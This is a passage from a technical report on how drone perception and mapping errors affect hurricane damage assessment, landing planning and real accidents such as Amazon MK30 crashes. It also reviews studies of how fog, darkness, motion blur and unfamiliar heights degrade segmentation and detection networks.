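Part of the offset comes from the satellite images and the outlines drawn from them, and part from the drone's positioning and the stitching. The study doesn't separate these causes, so an offset of 2.77 metres doesn't mean the drone map itself is wrong by that much. The direction and size of the offset also change within a single map, so moving all the outlines by the same amount, a common fix for satellite images, corrects some and leaves others out of place.

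The effect on the labels is less clear than on the outlines. With uncorrected outlines, the best network's macro F1 fell only from 0.554 to 0.524. The effect on individual maps can be far larger, as the group found when it used the system after real storms.

### Damage maps in the 2024 hurricanes

Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in August and September 2024. A state drone team photographed the affected areas for its own purposes and passed suitable images to the researchers, who ran the network on them remotely. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong.

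The worst problem arose at Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene. Because the wireless connection was slow, the field team sent a map shrunk to 15 megabytes, in which each pixel covered 25 centimetres of ground. The training maps had pixels of 2 to 13 centimetres. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the network on the full-resolution map, the labels changed for 82.6% of the buildings. Correcting the building outlines on that map changed 39.1% of the labels.

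These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected at Dekle Beach, so they probably rest on a very small sample. They measure how often two results differ, not how often either is wrong. If each building has one true label, at least one of two different labels is wrong, so 18 disagreements mean at least 18 errors across the two runs and at least nine in one of them. The true number could be much higher. Manzini and colleagues call the 39.1% a loss of performance in their later account of the deployment. But nobody had checked the buildings on the ground, and some of the original labels may have been the correct ones.

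The network took about 18 minutes to assess 415 buildings over the two storms, a total that appears to include the withheld results from Dekle Beach. Getting the images to the researchers took about a day each time, and in one case someone had to hand-deliver a map to the emergency managers. The researchers recommend running the network on a computer that travels with the drone team, which would also remove the main reason for shrinking the images.

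Responders first received coloured maps, map files and damage counts. Few could work with map files, and the one mapping specialist at the emergency centre during Debby was soon overloaded. At the managers' request, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. These are easier to use, but a reader who sees only an address and the words "major damage" can't tell whether the building's outline was over a neighbour's roof.

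Carnegie Mellon University reports that emergency managers in Florida and Pennsylvania used the building and road assessments in their response, but the researchers have not yet measured whether the system led to faster or better decisions. In September 2025, Manzini told the trade publication DroneLife (2025) that it was still in "early beta" and that the team would want to be involved in any deployment to check the system's behaviour.

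### When people disagree about the damage

The scores above treat the annotators' labels as correct. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 15,814 buildings that appear in both drone and satellite images from three hurricanes. People labelled the two sets separately, using the same damage scale. Some buildings had several satellite images, so the rate of disagreement depends on which one is compared with the drone image.

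| Comparison | Buildings or image pairs with different labels |
|---|---|
| People: drone image and satellite image | 29–36% |
| People: two satellite images of the same building | 7.4% |
| Network: original and corrected outlines, Dekle Beach | 39.1% |
| Network: shrunken and full-resolution map, Dekle Beach | 82.6% |

The low figure for pairs of satellite images suggests that careless labelling explains only a small part of the gap between drone and satellite labels. The satellite labels generally showed less damage. Of the buildings labelled "minor damage" in the drone images, more were labelled "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite images. The number of buildings labelled as destroyed was about the same in both, presumably because destroyed buildings are easier to recognise from any height.

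Manzini and colleagues warn against trusting drone labels just because the drone's pixels are about ten times finer. Damage from floods and storm surges may not be visible from above at all, and the researchers had no ground inspections to check the labels against. A network that reproduced the drone labels perfectly could therefore still be wrong about many buildings. They argue that a damage system should report a range of likely labels instead of a single one, and that its makers should tell emergency managers how far aerial labels may differ from an inspector's findings.

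### When a map guides the next flight

A route planner may take obstacles, landing sites and population density from a map before takeoff. Errors in the map then cause errors in the flight, even if the drone's own perception works perfectly. The alignment study warns that offsets increase the risk for robots that navigate by such data, although it did not test this in flight.

Suppose a strip of lawn 8 metres wide runs beside a road. The planner requires 3 metres of clearance, like SafeLand in the previous section, and chooses the middle of the strip, 4 metres from the kerb. Now suppose the map shows everything 2.77 metres too far towards the road. The planner does not detect the error, because the road and the lawn have shifted together on the map. But the coordinates it sends to the drone are only 4 − 2.77 = 1.23 metres from the real kerb, so more than half of the 3-metre margin on that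 side lies over the road. With an offset of 4.93 metres, the average for Hurricane Laura, the landing point is 93 centimetres into the road.

These offsets come from building outlines, and a landing map could be more or less accurate. The relevant error for the drone is the difference between the map's coordinates and those from its own positioning system. A planner could allow for errors of up to 5 metres by requiring 8 metres of clearance on the map, but it would then reject any strip less than 16 metres wide. In a city, that could rule out most sites.

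An obstacle missing from the map is more dangerous than one mapped slightly out of place, because the missing obstacle has no safety margin around it.

A population map can mislead a planner if the number of people in an area changes after the map is made, even if every position on it is correct. The expected number of people hit in a crash is roughly the population density multiplied by the area the drone strikes. If a map shows 100 people per square kilometre in a park and 500 in the housing next to it, a route over the park looks five times safer. On the day of a fair, with 5,000 people per square kilometre in the park, that route is ten times more dangerous than the one over the housing.

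A drone that checks its landing site with a camera on the way down may catch some of these mistakes, such as asphalt labelled as lawn. But this check may fail in the dark or in fog, and it offers less protection if the same network labelled both the map and the live images, because the network could repeat its mistake.

If a map labels a strip of road as lawn, every drone that loads the map will treat that strip as lawn until someone corrects the error. Errors made in flight often change with the light, height and viewing angle, so one drone may make a mistake that the next one avoids. However, a person has time to check a map before anyone relies on it, which is rarely possible with errors made during a landing.

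### Does human review catch the errors?

Reviewers find many errors, but a single review also misses many. When the researchers built their drone dataset, one reviewer checked each labelled image and corrected or sent back 10.4% of them. A committee then reviewed the complete maps and changed the labels of another 5.9% of the buildings.

The satellite labels needed more work. The 83 annotators came from two high schools, and the first reviewers edited or rejected 41.3% of their images. After those reviewers had approved every image, a committee still changed 23.9% of the labels, and a final inspection changed another 0.8%. The committee could compare all the satellite images of a building at once, which may explain some of its changes. These figures don't measure how many wrong labels the reviewers missed. Measuring that would take ground inspections or a test with deliberately planted errors.

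During the hurricanes, the researchers inspected all the network's results by hand before delivery. They withheld the Dekle Beach labels, which is good evidence that experts can recognise a badly flawed map. They don't report how many labels they corrected or missed on the other maps. They also say this oversight can't continue in its present form, because the research team won't be available for every disaster. Drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on site could examine. If people have to check every building again, they lose much of the time the network was meant to save.

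The eventual users might not do this checking. The researchers trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies to use the system, and the group asked only one question about how well the network performed. Most wanted to know whether the results would fit into their existing procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven said "maybe" and one said no.

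Human reviewers who see only the image face the same limit as the network. After Hurricane Laura, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency assessed homes in Lake Charles using drone images and inspections from passing cars. According to the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), these methods overstated the damage and left repairable houses "slated for demolition". Owners who had to rebuild also faced much stricter rules on how high a house must stand above flood level, at considerable cost. Manzini and colleagues write that the houses were demolished, but the National Academies' account doesn't say this. It also doesn't separate the errors made from drone images from those made from cars.

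The city eventually had local engineers reassess the houses to reverse the drive-by findings, which left damaged homes exposed to the weather for longer. Local officials later told the National Academies that they intended to stop inspecting homes and buildings remotely.

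## What have real drone accidents shown about perception?

In several of the accidents in this section, the drone's software or the people planning its route were wrong about where the ground or an obstacle was. Investigators have not blamed any accident in this section on a segmentation network.

The most reliable accounts come from official investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can open its own investigation. Much of the recent US record concerns Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. It flies itself, takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings at up to 33 metres a second and drops its parcel from about 4 metres. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication that has criticised the design, the MK30 weighs 35 kilograms empty and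 has no parachute.

### Mistaking the air for the ground

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 was coming in to land at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when its software cut the power to all six propellers at a height of 66 metres. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres. Without air resistance, a 35-kilogram drone falling 66 metres would hit the ground at 36 metres a second with about 23 kilojoules of energy, nearly three times as much as the falling medical drone that Guerin and colleagues considered.

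The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

The MK30 estimates its height with lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article based on NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. The false readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software switched off the motors.

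Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg described a light rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The NTSB also lists the conditions as good enough for visual flight, but that category concerns visibility and cloud, so it doesn't rule out light rain. Some later coverage, including an April article in DroneXL (2026), presents the rain as fact. The software update and the false altitude are well established, but rain is a plausible trigger that remains uncertain.

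Amazon and Bloomberg's sources also disagree about whether an older design would have prevented the crashes. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when the drone touched down. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. One unnamed source told Bloomberg that the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors in mid-air, because both switches would still have been extended.

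Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented an accident. It also said that it had found other ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 now uses several sensor inputs, but declined to describe them. Those details matter because a backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main sensor. Rain doesn't press a metal switch, but it could disturb a second lidar or a camera as well as the first lidar.

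Amazon paused its commercial drone flights in January 2025. It said the main reason was dust in Arizona that could interfere with altitude readings, rather than the crashes. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars in January 2024 after a different sensing failure. Its navigation software estimated the helicopter's speed by tracking small surface features, such as pebbles, between camera images. On its 72nd flight, the helicopter flew over sand ripples with very few features to track. Working only from transmitted data and photographs, NASA's investigators concluded that the software had probably misjudged the helicopter's movement. In the sequence they considered most likely, the helicopter then landed on the slope of a ripple with too much sideways speed and tipped sharply, and the strain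 snapped its rotor blades.

A learned segmentation model did not cause the lidar crashes or the Mars crash. The lidar measured a distance, and Ingenuity's software matched patterns between images without identifying what they showed. Even if a network had correctly labelled every pixel in Ingenuity's images of the ground as sand, the labels would not have revealed the helicopter's speed.

### Obstacles missing from the plan

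On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's accounts, as copied in the independent database NTSB Reports (2025) and in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
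| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first MK30 hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second MK30 sets off on its delivery |
| 09:58 | The second MK30 hits the crane |

The ground crew scanned the area twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday. The drones' planned route was about 61 metres above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 60 metres. The operator thought the drones had hit the crane at 46 to 50 metres, but the first drone's last recorded height was 61 metres.

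The first drone's data ended about 46 metres short of the crane, which an MK30 at top speed covers in 1.4 seconds. The published track shows the drone keeping its easterly heading until then, with no sign of a turn to avoid the crane. In its factual report, the NTSB does not say whether the drone's sensors detected anything, and it gives no probable cause.

Amazon finished its own review within a day. Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that the company was confident there had been no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, but added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Amazon also advertises a "best-in-class perception system". According to CNN, the company says this system can steer around clotheslines and trampolines missing from satellite images. These claims are hard to reconcile unless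 the system was never meant to detect a crane in the path of a cruising drone. In that case, the drones depended on a rooftop check that left a gap of about five hours.

The second collision raises a separate problem, because the drone set off more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended, on a route past the same crane. Either nothing in Amazon's procedures stopped departures after a drone was lost, or the information arrived too late, and the NTSB's account doesn't show which. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents many of the pilots who share low-level airspace with drones, argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a "systemic problem". Like the mapping errors in the previous section, an obstacle missing from a shared plan endangers every drone that uses the plan.

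A cargo drone built by Pyka hit a tree in West Virginia on 17 March 2026 because of a mistake about heights. According to the copy of the NTSB's findings in NTSB Reports (2026), staff measured the treetops near the runway as 14 metres above runway level. The trees stood on lower ground, but the planning software treated the 14 metres as height above that ground, so it placed the treetops too low. The staff had also missed one tree that was about 4.6 metres taller than those around it.

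The drone had made several passes to check its clearance, and two observers were watching the approach. Its wing still hit a tree about 18 metres above the ground, and the drone then struck a power line and broke up. The NTSB found that the probable cause was an incorrect obstacle height. It added that the drone had no lidar or similar sensor, which could have detected the tree and allowed the drone to abort the landing. This case supports having a second source of information, because a sensor on the drone would not have repeated the staff's measuring mistake.

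### An emergency landing onto a cart

The accident closest to this report's main example happened during a test of the MK30's emergency landing function, which Amazon calls "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING, the function switches the drone to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test at Pendleton in which testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. According to the NTSB findings reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it hit the cart on the way down and came to a stop beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no earlier mechanical fault. The NTSB gave the probable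 cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

The findings don't explain why it failed to do so. The sensors may have missed the cart, the software may have miscalculated its position, or the software may have detected it correctly but prioritized getting away from the drone above. Only the first would necessarily call for better detection. Because Amazon was trying to provoke failures, we can't infer from the crash how often the function fails in normal service.

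### Cables over back gardens

On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Nobody was hurt. The FAA's preliminary report, which Mint quotes, lists contact with the cable, the garage and power lines. The FAA is investigating, but the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate as of 23 November, according to Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026).

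Jim Brennan, whose wife had ordered the shampoo, told a local television station that he saw the drone under the wire and realised it would fly up into it. The drone had apparently come down past the cable without touching it. MK30s normally descend the last 43 metres or so vertically, so a climb straight back up should have missed the cable too. The drone may have drifted sideways while it hovered, or climbed along a different path, but no published finding explains why it hit the cable.

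The test at Pendleton shows that an MK30 can detect another drone overhead. A cable is much harder to detect, because it can be less than a pixel wide at the distance where a drone has to react. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, told WXYZ that some low-altitude locations aren't mapped well enough. He suggested putting more detection equipment on the aircraft. Extra equipment would address the problem if the MK30 failed to detect the cable, which is likely but not yet established.

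An MK30 had already hit an internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, also while climbing after a delivery. That time the drone came down under control, and Amazon told The Independent that "this was not a crash" (*Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*). The emergency landing function may have worked as intended, but it took over only after the drone had hit the cable.

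People flying drones also miss cables. In May 2026, a drone inspecting high-voltage lines in Sutton, London, flew into one. The pilot was flying by the camera image and relying on automatic obstacle avoidance, which was not designed to detect power lines, according to a list of minor accidents from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026). Another list, AAIB (2026), includes a drone in Kettering that began an automatic return home on a low battery and climbed into overhead lines. It also includes a police drone in Sheerness, Kent, that hit a telegraph cable on takeoff and then a bystander, whose injured hand needed hospital treatment. The pilot had deployed the drone in a hurry and had not identified the cable.

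### Accidents with other or unknown causes

In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the pavement. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that the crash caused minimal structural damage and no fire, and that Amazon was investigating the cause. In September, DroneXL asked Amazon what it had changed after this and earlier collisions, but received no answer.

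A drone can hit a building because it fails to detect the building, but also because its position estimate is wrong, a motor fails or a gust pushes it off course. Nothing published so far shows which of these caused the Richardson collision.

Other crashes have nothing to do with perception. On 1 June 2026, a police drone weighing more than 7 kilograms was searching for suspects in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, when one of its folding motor arms gave way. The drone fell from about 116 metres onto a residential road. UKNIP (2026) reports that a warning appeared nine seconds before the drone began to fail. The manufacturer, DJI, concluded that the arm had not been correctly installed, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the police checklist didn't require a check of the locking collars before every flight. The branch had investigated three similar accidents with the same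 model in 2021.

### How many accidents does perception explain?

Four of the British lists, which cover most of the period from August 2025 to May 2026, contain 20 accidents in total, four of which involved model aircraft.

| What went wrong | Accidents |
|---|---|
| The drone hit a power line or telegraph cable | 4 |
| It hit another fixed obstacle, such as a tree or building | 4 |
| It lost control or stopped responding | 5 |
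| A motor or engine stopped, or the drone overheated | 3 |
| A radio link or command failed | 3 |
| It fell for no known reason | 1 |

Eight of the 20 accidents (40%) were therefore collisions with fixed obstacles, or half if the model aircraft are excluded. But people were steering in most of these cases, including a night search in AAIB (2026) in which the drone hit an unseen power line. Automatic obstacle detection appears only in the Sutton entry, where the system was being used for something it wasn't designed to do. So perception explains a large share of these accidents only if it includes what pilots failed to notice, because the drone's own software explains very little.

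Even in a random sample, 8 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between about 20% and 60%. These accidents are not a random sample, because the lists leave out those that the branch investigated more fully. The entries also rely largely on pilots' accounts, and each list, including AAIB (2025), carries a warning that their accuracy "cannot be assured". Dronedesk's *AAIB record-only UAS investigation analysis* contains 415 such entries since July 2019. Counting all of them would narrow the range, but one short paragraph per accident would still rarely show what a drone's software had detected.

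The mix of accidents is different for the MK30, which uses onboard perception. According to public accounts, at least ten MK30s have had accidents since September 2024. Seven had a wrong altitude reading or hit a crane, cable or cart. Two others collided with each other during tests with a failed engine, and the tenth crashed in Richardson for reasons that remain unexplained. These counts include only accidents that became public, and three of the seven happened in tests.

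Official categories can also hide a perception failure. The NTSB's report on the cart collision lists it under "personnel issues" and pilot control, although the drone had detected the other aircraft and descended by itself. A search of accident records for sensor or software faults could easily miss it.

Many errors never enter these records. According to WXYZ, US operators must report incidents that involve serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone. A crash that destroyed an MK30 in an empty car park could fall below that threshold. Poor choices of drop site are usually documented even less. In August 2026, an Amazon parcel ended up in a swimming pool in Richmond, Texas, the second such delivery in a year. Amazon called it uncommon, but DroneXL points out that outsiders can't check this without knowing the number of flights.

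The few available figures give very different collision rates. DroneXL reports about 16,000 Prime Air deliveries up to February 2026. By then, four MK30s had hit obstacles on customer flights, two of them at the crane, or about one in 4,000 deliveries. Amazon has since said it delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026. If that means at least 200,000, at least 184,000 came after the first 16,000, with one widely reported collision, in Huntington Woods.

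On these numbers, the collision rate fell by a factor of more than 40. Software changes and extra inspections may have made the drones safer, but some collisions may have gone unreported, and the earlier delivery figure may be too low. A single collision is also weak evidence of a low rate, because the true rate could be five times as high and still produce only one by chance. At the present pace of nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, one collision per 184,000 deliveries would still mean about one a month.

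## How do weather, motion and unfamiliar scenes degrade perception?

Accident reports rarely show what a drone's software detected, so most of the evidence on why perception fails comes from experiments. They examine three causes. Weather, darkness, movement or a poor radio link can degrade the image. The drone may be flying at a height or camera angle that was missing from the training images. Or the scene may contain something new to the network, such as an unusual roof. The remedies differ, since a faster shutter can reduce blur but can't help a network whose training images contained no grass-covered roofs.

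### Damage to the image

Fog scatters light on its way from the ground to the camera. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HazyDet*, a collection of foggy drone images, use the standard formula for this:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × *t* + fog colour × (1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−β*d*)

Here *d* is the distance to the camera, β is the density of the fog, and *t* is the share of light from the ground that reaches the camera. If β is 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light gets through from 50 metres away and 14% from 100 metres. The difference in brightness between a road and a lawn shrinks by the same factor. A drone searching for a landing place from high up therefore has the least contrast when people and cars are also smallest in the image.

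Darkness makes images noisy. Light reaches the sensor as separate photons, and the number that arrives varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%. With 1/22 of the light, it collects about 450 and varies by about 21, or nearly 5%. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise along with the signal.

Rain adds streaks and a faint haze to camera images. It may disturb other sensors too, as it possibly did in the Amazon lidar crashes. Compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail, and may be unavoidable when a drone has to send images over a slow radio link.

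### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, the drone keeps moving, so each point on the ground leaves a streak across several pixels. The length of the streak is the distance the drone travels during the exposure, divided by the ground that one pixel spans:

blur in pixels = speed × exposure time / ground sampling distance

A drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 2 centimetres during an exposure of 1/500 of a second. If each pixel covers 1 centimetre of ground, the image blurs by two pixels. At twice the height, each pixel covers 2 centimetres, so the blur is one pixel.

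Rotation adds to the blur. If the camera tilts during the exposure, the image shifts by roughly the angle in radians times the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels and an exposure of 1/500 of a second, a tilt of 30 degrees (0.52 radians) a second causes a blur of 4,000 × 0.52 / 500, or about four pixels. That is twice the blur from forward flight, and it doesn't shrink with height. If the drone turns about the camera's own axis instead, the centre of the image stays sharp and the edges blur. A gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the camera steady, can remove much of the rotation but none of the forward movement.

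A camera needs a longer exposure in poor light, which increases motion blur. At an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the same drone's forward movement alone causes 33 pixels of blur, about two-thirds of the width of a person in the image. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but collects less light, so the image becomes noisier. Flying more slowly reduces the blur without shortening the exposure.

Kiran, Danda and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery*, measured how blur affects networks that detect weeds, standing water and other problems in fields. They simulated drone movement on sharp overhead images, which they contrast with real drone photographs. For each image, they generated a random combination of movement along three axes and rotation about three axes, warped the image to match the camera's position at successive moments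 of the exposure, and added up the warped copies.

The table gives the mIoU for SegFormer-B1, a widely used segmentation network, and for four versions of another network, HRNet. Severity 4 was the strongest blur tested.

| Network and training images | Sharp | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1, sharp images | 0.406 | 0.351 | – | 0.139 |
| HRNet, sharp images | 0.356 | 0.256 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
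| HRNet with the proposed remedy, sharp images | 0.418 | 0.350 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| HRNet, sharp and blurred images | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.288 | 0.204 |
| HRNet with the proposed remedy, sharp and blurred images | 0.380 | 0.338 | 0.310 | 0.244 |

The remedy adds a second path between network layers that passes on each value's rank within the image. A standard layer sets negative values to zero, so if blur weakens the response to a fine texture such as weeds until it drops below zero, the response is lost. With the second path, a weak response can survive if it is still stronger than others. At severity 4, this raised the IoU for weeds from 0.03 to 0.14.

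The remedy recovers only part of the loss, and Kiran and colleagues didn't test it on SegFormer. It also raises HRNet's score on sharp images, so some of the gain is unrelated to blur. Kiran and colleagues call the remedy the dominant factor in resisting blur, but their figures support this only at severity 2. At severity 3, the remedy added 0.068 to the standard network's score, while training on blurred images added 0.162.

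The severity scale is also questionable. Kiran and colleagues describe severity 3 as realistic for a farm drone flying at 5 to 10 metres a second with a 1/500-second exposure. By the formula above, the drone would move forward 1 to 2 centimetres during the exposure, or two pixels at most if each pixel spans a centimetre. Two pixels of blur seem unlikely to reduce a network's score by two-thirds. Most of the drop probably comes from the simulated rotation, or from settings harsher than those described. With blur along a single straight line at the same severity, the standard HRNet averaged 0.269, more than double its score with the complex movement.

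### Comparing different kinds of damage

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve image distortions, each at five severities. Three imitate outdoor conditions: cloud, haze, and changes in brightness and contrast. Six imitate camera or transmission faults: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, compression and missing strips. The last three rotate, resize or shift the image. The images come from satellites and aircraft, not drones.

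The researchers tested eight segmentation networks on aerial images of Potsdam, Germany. Each network lost 5 to 10 points of mIoU on average across the twelve distortions. ScaleMAE, the best of them on distorted images, scored 69% on clean images, about 64% with haze or motion blur, 55% with random noise, 50% with compression, and 42% with missing strips. At the strengths chosen for this test, faults in the camera or the data link lowered scores more than bad weather did.

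Which distortions do the most harm depends on the task, so a test on one task is a poor guide to another. When the networks had to name the type of scene instead of labelling every pixel (segmentation), motion blur was the worst distortion for nearly all of them. It cut the accuracy of one network, RVSA, from 85% to 23%, but lowered its segmentation score by less than 5 points.

A small drop in score can also be misleading. A version of GeoRSCLIP had the smallest average drop, but it scored only 51% without distortion and scored below ScaleMAE under all twelve distortions. A network's score in fog should matter more to a drone operator than how far that score fell.

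General models that take text prompts seem to degrade less. In their paper on ROSE-SAM3, Song and colleagues applied six distortions to eight datasets, and the average mIoU fell only from 57.3% to 54.7%. Noise lowered accuracy the most and shadow the least. Three of the datasets (UAVid, UDD and VDD) consist of drone images, while the others come mostly from aircraft and satellites. On VDD, mIoU fell by about half a point on average, even though the researchers had chosen the prompts using clean images.

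These small losses depend on the strength of the distortions, and each distortion was tested at only one strength. The simulated fog greys the whole image evenly, whereas real fog hides distant ground more than near ground. The simulated motion blur is only horizontal. Song and colleagues also found that blur and shadow still weakened boundaries and thin structures, which matter to a drone near a kerb or a cable.

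Detectors can miss small objects altogether in poor conditions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in aerial images. In simulated rain, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on one of the two datasets. Reducing the light to about 1/22 of its original level, which the researchers compare to dim dusk, cut recall to zero for all three detectors on both datasets. In 300 real night photographs from drones, only 2 of 759 people were detected.

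When a detector misses everyone in an image, it gives the same result as it would for empty ground, so the operator gets no warning unless a separate monitor raises one. Loss of contrast is not a reliable warning sign. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. The dust was brown and included coarse grain, which may explain the difference.

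### Other heights, places and seasons

A network can also fail on a sharp, well-lit image. A network that has learned to recognise cars from 20 metres may not recognise them from 80 metres, where they look a quarter as wide.

Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh measured this in simulated towns (*FlyAwareV2*, 2025). Each row of the table shows the mIoU of one network at three heights.

| Training height | Tested at 20 m | Tested at 50 m | Tested at 80 m |
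|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 48.6% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 50 m | 21.6% | 44.4% | 31.0% |
| 80 m | 9.6% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| All three | 42.9% | 41.4% | 40.5% |

The camera was tilted at 20 metres and pointed straight down at 80, so the angle changed as well as the height. The MESSI dataset isolates the effect of height because its camera always points down. As described earlier, networks trained on it performed better above their training height than below it. Barbato and colleagues' results are about equally poor in both directions, which suggests that the change of angle caused some of the decline.

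Training at several heights removes most of the problem in both datasets. In the simulated towns, networks trained this way scored 3 to 6 points lower than networks trained at the one correct height. In MESSI, Pinkovich and colleagues found that a network trained at four heights kept roughly the same accuracy from 120 metres down to 10. Resizing training images is cheaper but probably less effective, because enlarging a picture taken at 100 metres doesn't add the detail that a camera would record at 10.

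New places cause similar losses. Networks trained in a single simulated town scored 33 to 51% in that town, but only 3 to 16% in the others. The drop somewhat exaggerates the effect of a new place, because some towns lack some of the classes and networks trained there could not learn them.

One of MESSI's test neighbourhoods has buildings with grass on their roofs, and the best network sometimes confused these buildings with soft ground. Grass on a roof looks like a lawn from above, and a segmentation network with a fixed list of classes has to give every pixel one of those labels, however strange the object. A drone using this network could choose the roof as a landing place. The network in the work by Loera Ponce and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when it labelled a car as a landing marker.

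A familiar place looks different across the seasons because leaves hide the ground in summer and snow covers kerbs and road markings in winter. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, by Mokayed (2023), tests vehicle detectors on drone images taken in northern Europe in snowfall, patchy snow and bright sun on fresh snow. The paper says it is the first to study vehicle detection in snow with real drone images. *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2021) tests whether drones that find their position by comparing camera images with a map can match winter views of Swedish towns and countryside to a map made in summer. Neither paper measures segmentation, so they don't show how much accuracy a landing system would lose after snowfall.

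### Training for bad conditions

The most direct remedy is to include bad conditions in the training images. In Barbato and colleagues' simulation, with the labels merged into five broad classes, a network trained only on clear days scored 75% by day, 34% in rain, 14% at night and 10% in fog. Training on all four conditions raised the scores to 71% in rain, 55% at night and 62% in fog, and lowered the daytime score to 72%. The 52-point gain in fog far outweighs the 3-point loss in good weather.

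The gains varied more on real photographs. The same change of training raised the score in fog from 13% to 38%, but the score at night only from 21% to 23%. The researchers used software to add the fog, rain and darkness to ordinary UAVid images, because they considered flying in heavy rain or dense fog impractical. The results show that simulated training can help with real streets, but the study did not test it in real weather.

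*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests how well ground cameras detect drones in the sky under ten densities of simulated fog. Most of the loss in detection performance came in light to moderate fog, so a test with only one fog setting could easily miss the point at which detection fails. Training with fog improved detection at every density, but it lowered accuracy under clear skies by 9.1%, and detection still collapsed in the thickest fog.

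### Restoring the image first

Another approach is to clean up the image before it reaches the network. Feng and colleagues tested nine fog-removal methods on images fed to a detector that had been trained on clear drone images. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. On real fog, the detector scored 21.5 without fog removal. The best method raised this to 24.2, but none of the others added as much as one point, and three lowered the score. The same type of detector reached 33.4 when trained on foggy images instead.

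Restoring a foggy image can make detection less accurate because the software has to guess what the fog has hidden. It may smooth away a small car or invent a texture. One classic method raised detection accuracy by 4.5 points on simulated fog but lowered it by 0.9 on real fog. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, found that two weak methods reduced accuracy on HazyDet by 3 to 8 points. An image that looks clearer to a person is not necessarily better for a detector, so anyone who adds a restoration step should test the whole chain.

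### Thermal and depth sensors

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it doesn't need daylight. *Lights Out* (2026) describes a drone that finds its position at night by matching thermal images to a labelled 3D map. The thermal network was trained with a colour-image network as its teacher, which had an average IoU of 83.1%. The thermal network was less accurate but still identified buildings, vegetation and hard surfaces, which cover more than 90% of its images. That is enough to find the drone's position when the view contains several kinds of surface, but the method struggled when one class filled most of the image. A landing drone would also need to detect people, who take up very few pixels.

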